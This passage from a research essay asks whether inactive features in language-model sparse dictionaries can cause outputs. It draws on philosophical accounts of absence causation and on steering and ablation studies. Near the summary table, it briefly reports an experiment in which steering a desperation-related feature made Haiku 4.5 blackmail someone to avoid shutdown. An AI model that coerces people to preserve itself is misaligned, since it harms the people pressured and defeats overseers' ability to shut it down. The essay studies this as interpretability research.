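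This pattern doesn't always mean the inhibition is useful. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, which are enough to do it exactly, each output received contributions only from its own input. With fewer neurons, unrelated inputs both excited and inhibited the outputs, because the network had to store more features than it had room for. In a larger classifier, many different units in the later layers tended to receive large excitatory and inhibitory contributions on the same images, which suggests the same kind of interference.

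The one-ablation search would have this problem too. Removing an active feature slightly changes the pre-activations of very many unrelated features, and some that are near their thresholds will become active by accident. R would be listed whenever any active feature happened to lower its pre-activation by more than 0.1. A researcher could discard features that are listed for almost every prompt. But A would be listed for nearly every well-known name, which in the example is about 40 per cent of prompts, so the cut-off would have to be higher than that.

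TopK dictionaries cause a more basic problem. Removing one active feature always frees a place for the next feature in the ranking. If we ignore the other effects of each removal, all k ablations list the same extra feature, even if it is unrelated to the features we removed. Hamblin and colleagues mention TopK as a different way for a network to suppress features. For this search, it would be better to test whether removing a feature raises another's pre-activation, rather than whether the other becomes active.

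### When several features share the work

The search can also miss a real case of suppression. In Haiku, the features that suppress the "can't answer" features work in groups. Suppose six features each lower A by 1, instead of K lowering it by 6. Removing any one of them raises A's pre-activation only to 1, which is not above the threshold, so the search doesn't list A. To find A, it would have to remove features two at a time, and 2,350 active features make about 2.8 million pairs.

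Removing features in groups would take less computation. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which they say is laborious and probably loses information. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automatic method that first keeps only the smallest set of features carrying 95 per cent of the influence on the output, typically reducing 600–5,000 features to 200–700. That first step would be a mistake here, because an attribution graph shows no influence passing from K through the inactive A, so the method could drop K before grouping the rest.

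A rule that requires suppression also excludes some absences that we would want to cite. No one stopped the gardener from watering the plant, so the rule would not count his failure to water it as a cause. A language model might likewise fail to recognise a harmful request because it never learned that phrasing. H would then be inactive with nothing suppressing it, and the search would return nothing, even though the developer needs to know that H was inactive. Swain and Dutta say that features the input doesn't drive have no influence on the output. That is true of what these features actually contribute, but they would have influenced the output had they been active.

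The suppression rule can treat the same inactive feature differently in different contexts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a feature that is active on tokens inside square brackets. An opening bracket activates it, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses most of that activity. Just after a closing bracket, the in-bracket feature is inactive because it was suppressed, so the rule would let us cite its absence. The rule would not let us cite its absence in a sentence without brackets, where nothing activates it. This distinction seems sensible.

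### Holes in a heart and gaps in a dictionary

A philosophical version of this idea requires an absence to depend on something that exists. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* starts with a heart defect, present at birth, in which a hole between the two sides of the heart leaves the blood short of oxygen. Surgeons can patch the hole with Gore-Tex, a synthetic material. Before surgery, the hole contains neither heart tissue nor Gore-Tex, and either would have prevented the shortage, but doctors blame only the lack of tissue.

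The paper's explanation is that a hole depends on its host. If the heart is destroyed, so is the hole, and only heart tissue can make the hole stop existing, since a patch merely fills it. An absence in a material object therefore counts as a cause, provided that the conditions of a general theory of causation hold, if it

1. can't exist without that particular object, and
2. is an absence of the kind of stuff the object is made of.

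The paper adds the criterion that an absence at a surface must depend on a particular surface and be the absence of a kind of thing that was there earlier. If a Gore-Tex patch irritates the heart and a surgeon removes it, the absence of Gore-Tex causes the inflammation to subside. Surgeons also make patches from cow tissue, but its absence doesn't cause the inflammation to subside, because there was never any there.

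Feature A's inactivity is a dependent absence in a loose sense, because it depends on K, while H's inactivity would continue without K. But a hole in a heart depends on the heart in a different way, since destroying the heart removes the hole without putting tissue in its place, whereas removing K makes A active. A's inactivity also doesn't need K in particular, since another known-name feature could keep A inactive.

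The condition about kinds has no good equivalent. A feature has no material, and if we say that a dictionary is made of features, every absent feature is of the right kind. The surface criterion transfers better, because a feature can be active on one token and inactive later, and it fits the in-bracket feature well. For A, however, the absence would count if the user had asked about an unknown person before the famous one, but not if the famous person came first. It would be odd for the explanation of the second answer to depend on that order.

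The paper suggests that its account could extend to absences in systems, such as the missing track that makes a magnetic train fall. A language model is a system, but A and H are both parts of it, so this extension wouldn't separate them. The paper also expresses doubt about failures to act, for a reason that applies here. With holes, we have to choose between different kinds of missing stuff, but with the plant we have to choose between people who all failed to do the same thing. Inactive features are like the people, because the dictionary supplies millions of individual candidates to choose from.

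### One feature or a whole family

The rules so far assume that we cite a single feature. Phil Dowe, who denies that absences are strictly causes, has suggested describing them at the right level of detail. Bernstein explains this with a bird that is trained to peck at blue things and pecks at a turquoise object. The object's being turquoise is too specific to be the cause, since the bird would have pecked at any other shade of blue. Its being coloured is too general, while its being blue is proportional to the effect.

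Dowe applies the same test to the plant. "Not watered by the gardener" is too specific, because the plant would have survived if the Queen had watered it instead. "Received no substance" is too general, because apple juice wouldn't have helped. The plant died because it received no water. Dowe accepts that the gardener's failure therefore wasn't a cause.

This is useful for sparse dictionaries, because they often contain several features that do nearly the same job. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows a neuron with two transcoder features that match it equally well, each responding over a slightly shifted range. Suppose training had divided A into three features that would each reach 2 without K, and that each unit of K lowers each feature by 0.5. All three are then inactive at K = 4. Switching on one of them lowers the gap from 3 to 1, so the model still answers. Switching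 on all three lowers it to −3, so the model apologises. The absence of all three together therefore passes the simple test, although the absence of any one alone does not.

The one-ablation search finds such a family without anyone having to define it, because removing K activates all three features. For this to work, step 3 must switch them on as a group as well as one at a time. The group might also include unrelated features that K happens to suppress.

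Another way to find a family is to compare dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies autoencoders for an image model that were trained from different random seeds. Since one feature in the first autoencoder may be split across several in the second, the method builds a replacement by adding features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brings the total contribution closest to the original's. A researcher could collect the counterparts of A this way, but only from inputs on which A is active, so if A is inactive on a prompt, its family has to come from other prompts.

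Ameisen and colleagues note that a specific feature sometimes fires in place of a general one, so that the general feature responds to, for example, American cities except New York and Los Angeles. If a "can't answer" feature had such an exception for athletes, it could be inactive on a question about an unknown athlete even when the model declined to answer. Its inactivity on a question about a famous athlete would then not explain why the model answered, and a researcher would have to check the more specific feature too.

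### Bernstein's objections

Dowe's test depends on the relation between a general property and its more specific forms, such as blue and turquoise. Bernstein argues that negative properties don't stand in this relation. Anything turquoise is blue, but something that isn't turquoise may still be blue. Instead, anything that isn't blue isn't turquoise. Two turquoise things resemble each other in colour, but two things that aren't turquoise needn't resemble each other at all. Nothing can be both turquoise and aqua all over, but most things are neither. A way of not being blue also needn't be a colour, since being the number 17 is as much a way of not being blue as being orange is.

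She is right about families of features. If a whole family is inactive, each member is inactive, but one member's inactivity doesn't imply the family's, and all the members can be inactive at once. A single feature, however, is inactive when its pre-activation is at or below the threshold, so pre-activations of −2 and 0.9 are two specific ways of being inactive. Each implies inactivity, the feature can't have both at once, and two prompts that give it a pre-activation of −2 are alike in that respect. The relation Dowe needs therefore holds for a single feature, but it provides only more or less precise descriptions of one absence, and the question was how to group several.

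Bernstein's other objection is stronger. The original problem was to choose between the gardener, the Queen and everyone else who didn't water the plant, and all these failures are at the same level of detail. Dowe's test chooses between descriptions at different levels, and it selects a property of the plant, its not receiving water. So by this test nothing outside the plant caused its death, and we still have no reason to prefer the gardener to the Queen.

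The same happens when we apply the test to the divided A. The inactivity of one member is too specific, because the other two could be active without it, which would bring the gap to −1 and produce an apology. By Dowe's reasoning, the inactivity of the whole family is also too specific, because the model would have apologised if H had been active while the family was not, just as the plant would have survived if the Queen had watered it. The proportional absence is that nothing lowered the gap by more than 3. This covers A, H and P, and it is a property of the output scores, so it adds little to the fact that the model answered.

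We can still use the idea in a more limited way, by grouping near-duplicates before asking which absences to cite. The group then depends on how we define a duplicate. If two features only need to produce similar words, A and H might belong together, since the apologies they lead to both begin with "I". If duplicates must also respond to similar inputs or share a suppressor, H does not belong in the group.

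## How many inactive features change the output at realistic strengths

The selection rules all apply to inactive features that would change the output, but nobody knows how many of these there are. The earlier figure of 3,000 for the largest Haiku dictionary is based on the assumption that one feature in 10,000 has an effect as large as P's. If the true share is one in ten million, there are only three, and a researcher can report them all without a selection rule. Most published experiments don't show what the true share is, because they change features that were already active.

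### Switching on features at random

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, came closest to a direct test. They picked 100 features at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2,600 and 4,200 in total), using dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer. They ran each model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised one feature at a time by ten times the value of the strongest active feature on that prompt.

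Arad and colleagues used each feature's decoder direction to list the 20 tokens it should promote most. Their output score is roughly the rise in the probability of the best-placed token on that list. About 60 per cent of the features scored below 0.01, so the other 40 per cent raised the probability of one of their listed tokens by about a percentage point or more.

Arad and colleagues don't report which of the sampled features were inactive beforehand, but nearly all must have been. If 100 of 16,384 features are active on a token, a random sample of 100 will include fewer than one active feature on average. If the same 40 per cent of all features in the smaller model's 26 layers passed the test, that would be about 170,000 of 426,000.

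This seems to support the idea that the list is long, but the intervention was very strong. In the invented example, the strongest active feature, K, has a value of 4, so the same procedure would set every inactive feature to 40. Even G, the bridge feature, would then lower the gap from 3 to −1 and produce an apology. The 40 per cent figure shows what many features can do when pushed hard, but it is weak evidence of what they do at their normal values. It may also be too low, since a feature can change the answer without promoting any of its own top tokens.

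Arad and colleagues also found that features which respond to a concept often fail to promote it. They gave each feature an input score, the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among its top 20 tokens. In the first half of the model, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When they amplified it strongly, the model continued "She saw a" by repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to a suitable strength led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

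We can't tell from a feature's label what its absence prevents. A feature that responds to harmful requests might not promote refusal at all, and H has its effect in the invented example only by assumption. Che and Li's finding that Gemma's unknown-entity feature barely affects refusals at natural values may be an example of this.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders with 128 features on a tiny network whose true features were known. Some dictionary features pointed in almost exactly the direction of a true feature but were never active when that feature was present. In five pairs of opposite directions, removing such a feature had no effect, while raising it still moved the output towards the true feature. A test that switches features on would therefore count such a feature's inactivity as a cause, although the feature would have been inactive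 even if the concept had been present. The evidence from a real model is slight. Bal looked for 83 concepts in a dictionary for GPT-2 small and found a close match for seven, one of which had no causal effect.

### Features that were already active

Several studies from 2026 measure effects across whole dictionaries. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated how many features matter to the output of Gemma-2-2B on 200 passages of ordinary text. They multiplied each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, then averaged the absolute value of the product. They counted the features that scored above a threshold, but they had set the threshold so that exactly 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, or 328 features, would pass. The count of 328 is therefore a result of how they chose the threshold. Inactive features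 score zero because their value is zero, as in an attribution graph.

Between their smallest dictionary and one 64 times larger, the number of features active on more than one token in 10,000 grew by a factor of 15.6, but the number above the threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35, to 1,427. If inactive features behave like active ones in this respect, a larger dictionary may add fewer influential inactive features than its size suggests.

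Another experiment by Sarkar and Deka did activate features that are normally zero. Replacing the trained encoder with random weights made nearly all 16,384 features active at some point and raised the number above the threshold from 328 to 3,040, about 19 per cent of the dictionary. They conclude that the trained encoder mainly works by keeping features off. The result suggests that the model responds to the directions of many of those features. But the random encoder gave features arbitrary values and activated many at once, so 19 per cent isn't an estimate of how many would matter individually at normal values.

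Liu and Deng analyse features from the weights alone, so their analysis includes inactive features. By their criteria, about 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent group of words, such as several forms of "trust". However, these criteria depend on cut-offs they set at the median of one layer, and they checked the effects only by removing active features.

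Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's collection of preliminary results, compared features that look alike. When they asked a model the colour of grass, two of the active features responded to the word "green" and promoted it. Lowering one changed the answer to "Red", but lowering the other had no effect. The second feature was mostly connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, lowering that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

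They collected ten groups of three to five such look-alikes, and in each group only one feature changed the answer. They chose the groups for this property, so the result doesn't mean that one look-alike in four is effective, but it does show that shared labels and top words are a poor basis for treating absent features as duplicates. A language model shown examples of what activates each feature was only a little better than chance at guessing the effective one, with an average score of 0.457 (0 is perfect and 0.5 is a random guess). Also showing it each feature's top words and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355.

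A feature's effect on one prompt may also not carry over to others. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature on many prompts and compared the changes in the scores of the output tokens. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features involved in copying or rule-following had especially scattered effects, presumably because the word to be copied differs between prompts. If inactive features vary as much, a researcher can't reuse one list of a dictionary's influential inactive features across prompts.

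| Study | Model and dictionary | Features changed | Strength | Inactive beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, 16,000 features per layer | 2,600 and 4,200 | raised by 10 times the strongest active value | nearly all, by inference |
| Bal | toy network, 128 features | matches for 22 true features | removed, and raised | some |
| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 16,000 to 1 million features | whole dictionary, by estimate | each feature's own value | no, except with random weights |
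| Liu and Deng | Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 100 per layer | set to zero | no |
| Goel and colleagues | cross-layer transcoder | ten groups of 3–5 | lowered | no, in the worked examples |
| Hoang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, three dictionaries of 65,000 features | 1,167 to 7,715 for facts, fewer for copying and rules | set to zero | no |

Goel and colleagues also raised several features related to desperation in Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses to blackmail anyone in this scenario. Raising one of the features made it blackmail, and raising the others had no effect. Goel and colleagues don't report whether the features were inactive beforehand.

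### Which value to set, and what counts as a change

In the invented example, the number of inactive features that count as causes depends on the value they are set to and on how large a change in the output is required. The table shows how many of the four features (A, H, P and G) pass each test. The probability of an answer is 95 per cent before any change.

| Value set | Any fall in the probability of answering | Fall of 5 points or more | Apology instead of answer |
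|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, just over the threshold | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| normal value (6, or 8 for G) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 31 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The result depends heavily on the strength when only apologies count, but not at all when any fall counts, because then every feature passes at every strength.

Counts from real dictionaries are also sensitive to the threshold. When Sarkar and Deka lowered it to a tenth of its original level, the number of features above it grew 21-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, compared with 4.35-fold at the original threshold. At 0.3 of the original level, the number grew 12-fold. An appendix reports growth of 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds between a quarter and four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure. The loosest thresholds come closest to counting any change in probability, and Sarkar and Deka say that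 signal and noise are no longer separable at those thresholds.

Requiring only a different output is a problem because a strong enough push usually damages the text. The model that repeated "school" gave a different output, but we can't learn from this why it would otherwise have written a normal sentence. In their tests of longer text, Arad and colleagues dealt with this by discarding strengths that made a feature's words appear more than three times on average in each passage of up to 20 tokens. In the invented example, a researcher should require the apology itself, not just the loss of the answer.

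Strength also affects which other features become active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) used five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for small open Pythia models. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 16 or 32 are active on a token. Li multiplied the value of one active feature by a constant and checked whether the set of active features in the next layer changed.

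| Feature's value multiplied by | Cases where the next layer's active set changed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19–25% |
| 0 | 74–89% |
| 4 | 95–99% |

The inactive feature nearest the cut-off was usually so close that a small push could activate it. This supports the worry that a search for inactive features that become active after one ablation would list many of them by accident.

Li's results also give a reason to doubt that a newly active feature marks a large change in the model. When a feature's pre-activation passes the cut-off, the feature's value jumps from zero to about the cut-off, even if the pre-activation has barely moved. Li found that the values of features that entered or left the active set typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as their pre-activations. An improved attribution graph, which predicts which features will enter and leave, was much better at predicting feature values.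 But when Li put those values back into the model, the resulting predictions of its choice between singular and plural verbs were less accurate than the ordinary graph's, because the jumps added up to a larger change than the model makes.

Estimating effects from the slope, without rerunning the model, works best for small changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* on four pairs of model and dictionary, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The slope closely matched the effect of small steps. When they increased the step to match each feature's maximum observed value, the slope was still a better guide than the feature's statistical association with the answer. For removals that had some effect, the slope predicted the right direction 91 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for association.

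Guo and colleagues give the example prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with 34.9 per cent probability. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent. This is a reason for caution about rules that select inactive features by frequency, because how often a feature is active alongside a behaviour is a poor guide to its effect. Guo and colleagues chose features that were informative on the tasks, so they did not test features that were inactive throughout the prompt.

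### Which token to change

The number of inactive features that change the output also depends on where in the prompt the researcher activates them. Activating a feature at the last token can affect the next word directly, while activating it earlier affects the next word only if attention carries the effect forward.

Suppose the prompt in the invented example has ten tokens, and a feature has its full effect on the output when it is added at the last token, 40 per cent of that effect at the last token of the person's name, and 5 per cent at each of the other eight. Suppose there is also a fifth inactive feature, Q, which has a normal value of 6 and lowers the gap by 0.3 per unit.

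| Where the feature is set | Features that produce an apology |
|---|---|
| last token | A, H, P |
| end of the name | none |
| all ten tokens | A, H, P, Q |

Setting A at the end of the name lowers the gap by only 2.4, so the model still answers. Setting Q at the last token lowers the gap by 1.8, which also isn't enough to stop the model from answering, but setting Q everywhere lowers it by 3.24.

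Setting a feature at every token is simple, but if the feature normally responds to one word, this may never happen naturally. Testing each token separately is closer to what is required to claim that a feature's absence caused an output, because a feature is inactive at a particular token. Guo and colleagues raised features at the last token only but removed them at every token except the first, so their two sets of results can't be compared to find the effect of position. No published study appears to compare how many inactive features change the output at different tokens.

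### States the model never reaches

The strongest objection to these tests is that setting a feature to a large artificial value may put the model into a state it would never enter on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, often put models into such states. They note that some of the experiments on Haiku multiplied feature values by up to 15.

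They illustrate the danger with a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, by a score that is zero for class B and positive for class A. The score is the sum of three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. A researcher takes the average difference between the two classes and adds it to a class-B example. In one of the two examples, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, so the network now classifies it as A. But all of this increase comes from the third unit, which is zero on every natural input of either class. The experiment seems to show how the network recognises class A, but it has activated a pathway that the network never uses for this.

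Choosing a normal value for the feature doesn't remove the problem. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a disc of radius 1 whose points represent natural states. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The same is true of the invented example, where 4 is a normal value for K and 6 is a normal value for A, but no prompt produces both.

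The difference doesn't matter if it doesn't affect later layers, or if the researcher claims only that A's direction can produce an apology. It does matter if she claims that the model answered because A was inactive, since that suggests the model would have apologised in its usual way if A had been active. She could check this by lowering K to zero, since A then becomes active by itself and the apology comes from a state that is common on other prompts. For H, she could use a harmful request that names the same person, which activates both K and H naturally.

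Some departure from what the model normally does is unavoidable, because the feature was inactive. Guo and colleagues report that almost all of the typical steering change lay outside the directions in which their recorded activations varied. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and activations from eleven prompts can vary in no more than ten directions out of thousands. Almost any change would fall outside so few directions, and they caution that a wider sample of prompts might vary in more.

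Even so, the objection considerably weakens the 40 per cent figure from Arad and colleagues, because a feature set to ten times the strongest active value is not a close possibility by Bernstein's standard.

### Features that act together

Testing features one at a time can also make the list too short. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, made this point about causal methods in interpretability generally. When either of two causes would have been enough, as with the lightning and the arsonist's match, removing one at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommended that researchers also inject high activations into inactive components, and count a component if either change affects the behaviour. This helps find backups, but it also adds thousands of irrelevant absences to the list.

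Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect. Sparse features are an exception in principle, because a feature stays inactive until its input passes a threshold. For example, several known-name features can together suppress A so strongly that removing any one of them leaves A inactive.

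A test that switches on one feature at a time would miss a family such as the three features in the example where training divides A, so it has the same weakness. Arad and colleagues, including Mueller, listed the use of a single feature as a limitation of their study a year later. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) again found that choosing the features with the best statistical scores steers a model poorly. Features whose directions resembled that of a trained probe had comparable effects, which suggests that researchers should include such relatives. However, this evidence concerns promoting a behaviour and doesn't show how often an absent family matters when no member does on its own.

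Testing combinations exhaustively isn't practical. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and the largest Haiku dictionary has about 450 trillion.

### The missing census

No one appears to have published a census of inactive features. It would require switching on every inactive feature at its normal value, one token at a time, across a set of ordinary prompts, and recording both the change in probability and the new output. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features, a ten-token prompt would need about 164,000 reruns. That is a lot of computation but possible for a small model, while a dictionary of 30 million features would be out of reach.

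A researcher could use slopes to draw up a shortlist and rerun only those features, but it isn't clear how many features the shortlist would miss. Sarkar and Deka compared their slope-based scores with exact results for 1,000 features, though none of their tests started from an inactive feature. When they replaced activations with values from another run, the two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation was only 0.36 when they set features to zero and 0.19 when they used averages.

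The number of inactive features that can change the output would also depend on the prompt. After "In my experience," many tokens have similar probabilities, so a small change can alter which one is most likely. When a model assigns a high probability to basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, a feature has to overcome a much larger gap between the top token and the others. The number of inactive features that can do that at their normal values could be far smaller than experiments on neutral prompts suggest, and nobody seems to have measured it.

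## Whether an entirely normal absence can be a cause

Counting the inactive features that could have changed the answer would show whether A is one of three or one of 3,000, but it wouldn't settle whether to cite A when the model knows the answer. In that case A is inactive, as it should be, and the answer still depends on its being inactive. Under a rule that requires something to have gone wrong, there is nothing to cite, but under other rules A is the first absence to mention.

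### Absences in systems that work

In double prevention, one thing brings about an effect by stopping something else from preventing it. This is a common way to hold a process ready and release it at the right moment. Skow gives several biological examples. Calcium makes a muscle fibre contract by stopping the protein tropomyosin from preventing the contraction. In the bacterium E. coli, a protein represses the genes for the enzymes that break down lactose, and lactose inactivates that protein. Both the muscle and the bacterium work properly only if the preventer is out of action at the right time, so the absence in the middle of the process is normal.

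Haiku's "can't answer" circuit is one of several that Lindsey and colleagues describe as active by default until contrary evidence overrides them. This default makes sense because a model can have features for the people it knows but not for everyone it doesn't. Because the circuit is active by default, a correct answer about a famous person normally involves the absence, or at least the weakening, of a "can't answer" feature.

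### Two revolvers

*Absence and Abnormality* uses double prevention to argue against norm-based accounts of causation by absence. It separates two proposals that many philosophers treat as one:

- The normal proposal is McGrath's rule, which requires the missing thing to be a normal preventer of the effect.
- The categorical claim says that absences are causes only if they are abnormal. Beebee's version of the rule implies it.

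The proposals agree about house plants, but they disagree about a single-action revolver, which works like this:

1. The shooter draws the hammer back by hand. This coils a spring, and a catch called the sear blocks the hammer.
2. The shooter pulls the trigger, which moves the sear out of the way.
3. The spring uncoils, the hammer strikes the bullet and the gun fires.

Pulling a gun's trigger only removes an obstacle, so the link between the trigger and the shot is an absence: the sear, the catch that holds the hammer back, is not blocking it. This absence is statistically normal, because guns are usually uncocked and the sear of an uncocked gun blocks nothing. It is functionally normal too, since the sear is supposed to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger. Moral rules and customs don't apply to a catch. The categorical claim therefore implies that this absence didn't cause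 the shot. According to the paper, this is implausible and would leave a gap in the chain of causes from the trigger to the bullet.

The paper accepts that we shouldn't take the trigger into account when we judge whether the sear's position is statistically normal, because a cause usually makes its effect likely. It doesn't accept this for functional norms. A high barometer reading is correct if high pressure produced it but a malfunction if the needle is stuck, so we can't judge the reading without knowing its cause. Similarly, a researcher has to leave K out of the description of the prompt to decide whether A's inactivity is unusual, but she has to know whether K is active to decide whether A is doing its job.

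McGrath's rule gives the right result for the single-action revolver. If something had prevented the shot in a normal way, the shooter would probably have cocked the gun but not pulled the trigger, and the sear would have held the hammer back. The sear is therefore a normal preventer, and its not blocking the hammer is a cause of the shot.

McGrath's rule fails for a double-action revolver, in which pulling the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear could stop this gun from firing only if the mechanism cocked the hammer and then failed to release it, which would be a malfunction. The sear is therefore not a normal preventer, so under the rule its not blocking the hammer isn't a cause, although it contributes to the shot in the same way as before. A defender could reply that the sear is still the most normal preventer available. The paper tests this reply with an imagined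 revolver whose sear is its most reliable part and whose other parts each have a 50 per cent chance of malfunctioning. That sear is the part least likely to prevent a shot, but its release still seems to cause one.

The paper concludes only that both proposals face a challenge. It leaves open that someone might repair them, or that surveys might show that people don't usually call such absences causes. It also mentions research by Livengood and Sytsma that found some evidence against the assumption that every link in a causal chain is a cause. Participants were more willing to call the link a cause in purely mechanical cases where it worked as it should.

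Skow would deny that an absence comes between the trigger pull and the shot in a single-action revolver. The sear pushes against the spring until the shooter pulls the trigger, and then it stops. He counts stopping as a change, and so as an event, not an omission. The double-action revolver is harder to classify, because the sear holds the hammer for an instant at most.

Feature A was never active on the token, so its inactivity is a real absence and Skow's objection doesn't apply to it. But for the same reason, K isn't a cause on Skow's account, which weakens the comparison with guns.

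Woodward thinks we call double prevention causation when the dependence is insensitive to changes in background conditions. K does well by this standard, because on assistant prompts the answer stops depending on K only if H or P is active, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. Skow replies with an example in which Suzy shoves a pillar that is propping up another. If the room had been slightly warmer or cooler, somebody else would have shoved the pillar if she hadn't. The dependence is therefore sensitive, but her shove still seems to cause the second pillar to fall. This is a good objection to making insensitivity necessary for causation, but it gives no reason to exclude K.

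### A correct answer about a famous person

In the invented example, K corresponds to the trigger, A to the sear, and the features that promote the answer to the spring. K is active on prompts about well-known people, and A is inactive on 98 per cent of them, as it should be if the model knows the answer.

The Michael Jordan prompt resembles the double-action revolver because, in Haiku, the features for Jordan both promote "Basketball" and activate the features that suppress "can't answer". There is no obvious normal version of this question in which "Basketball" is promoted but the "can't answer" features block it.

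The result of McGrath's rule then depends on how we describe the same output. Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "sport" triggers a general pathway for naming a sport, which also supported "Basketball". That pathway was active on the Michael Batkin prompt too, but the "can't answer" features outweighed it. We therefore cite the absence of the "can't answer" features if the effect to explain is that the model named a sport, because they are normal preventers of that effect, but not if the effect is that it said "Basketball".

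The other rules divide as follows when the model answers correctly.

| Rule | Is A's inactivity cited? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison prompt with an unknown name | yes | A is 6 on the comparison prompt |
| Suppression | yes | K keeps A below its threshold |
| Default set by an ordinary conversation with no familiar name | yes | A's default is 6 and its value is 0 |
| Frequency among prompts where K is active | no | A is inactive on 98 per cent of them |
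| Prescriptive norm, answer when the answer is known | no | the model followed the policy |

These rules differ on whether an explanation of correct behaviour should mention an absence at all, not on profligacy, since none of them cites H, P or G. Under the last two rules, the explanation would list K and the features that promote the answer but wouldn't show how K helped.

### Replies on behalf of norms

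A defender of norms can compare the prompt with all assistant prompts, among which A's inactivity is unusual. Besides raising the reference class problem, this makes the causes of one answer again depend on what other users ask. *Absence and Abnormality* makes the same point about guns. Nobody would say that releasing the sear causes the shot only in places where people usually keep their guns cocked.

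Widening the class also works only for models that refuse by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. On a benchmark of 784 factual questions, this model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147, all of which were about events after the end of its training data. A feature active only when the model refused would therefore be inactive on 81 per cent of the benchmark, and its inactivity would be normal. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. The paper suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text.

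This may be the right result for Qwen on questions about older facts, since nothing was prompting a refusal. It looks wrong when a question mentions a recent year and the model answers correctly, because refusal was a real possibility, regardless of what the model does with other questions.

Another reply is to grade features as causes instead of dividing them into causes and non-causes. A then ranks above H, P and G because the state in which K is off and A is active is much more common than any state in which one of the others is active. This holds even when K is on for most prompts, the case in which the stricter requirement of an equally normal alternative excluded A.

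But grading leaves H and P on the list as weaker causes, along with every other feature that could have changed the output, so the researcher still needs a cut-off. The ranking also depends on letting K change along with A. If K has to stay on, H outranks A, as it did when the replacement values came only from prompts where K is active. A ranks higher only because the researcher can imagine an unfamiliar name, and a comparison prompt makes that assumption explicit.

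The third reply, which was also open to Beebee, is to count K as a cause because the answer depends on it, and to treat A's inactivity as only a link in the chain. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell distinguishes a pre-selective concept of causation, which ignores what is relevant or salient to us, from a selective one, which takes it into account. A norm theorist could accept A's inactivity as a cause in the pre-selective sense and use norms only for the selective one.

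That is the most reasonable of the three replies, but it gives up the claim that only abnormal absences are causes. The answer depends on both A and H, so the reply also doesn't explain why only A is a link. The obvious explanation is that K suppresses A but not H, which is the suppression rule.

Citing K alone also loses information if K affects the output in more than one way. In the version of the example where K also helps the model recall the fact, the gap is −1 + K − A. Removing K lowers the gap from 3 to −7, a fall of 10. If we remove K but keep A at zero, the gap falls only to −1. So four points of K's effect come from recall and six from suppressing A, and we can't separate the two without mentioning A. Real models may have both routes, since the entity directions that Ferrando and colleagues studied also affect attention.

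Treating every link as a cause creates a further difficulty, which Skow takes from Ned Hall. Suzy drops a branch above a bottle, Billy trips while running to catch the branch, and the bottle breaks. His running caused the trip, and the trip prevented him from saving the bottle, but his running didn't cause the bottle to break. Similarly, in Haiku, any name activates the "unknown name" features by default, and a famous name then suppresses them. The famous name is partly removing an obstacle that it created by being a name. Comparing Jordan with Batkin avoids counting this removal as a contribution to the answer, because both prompts contain a name.

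### An experiment to separate the rules

Tools for a test already exist. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models, and the software that Hanna and colleagues describe can switch on the features that these graphs omit.

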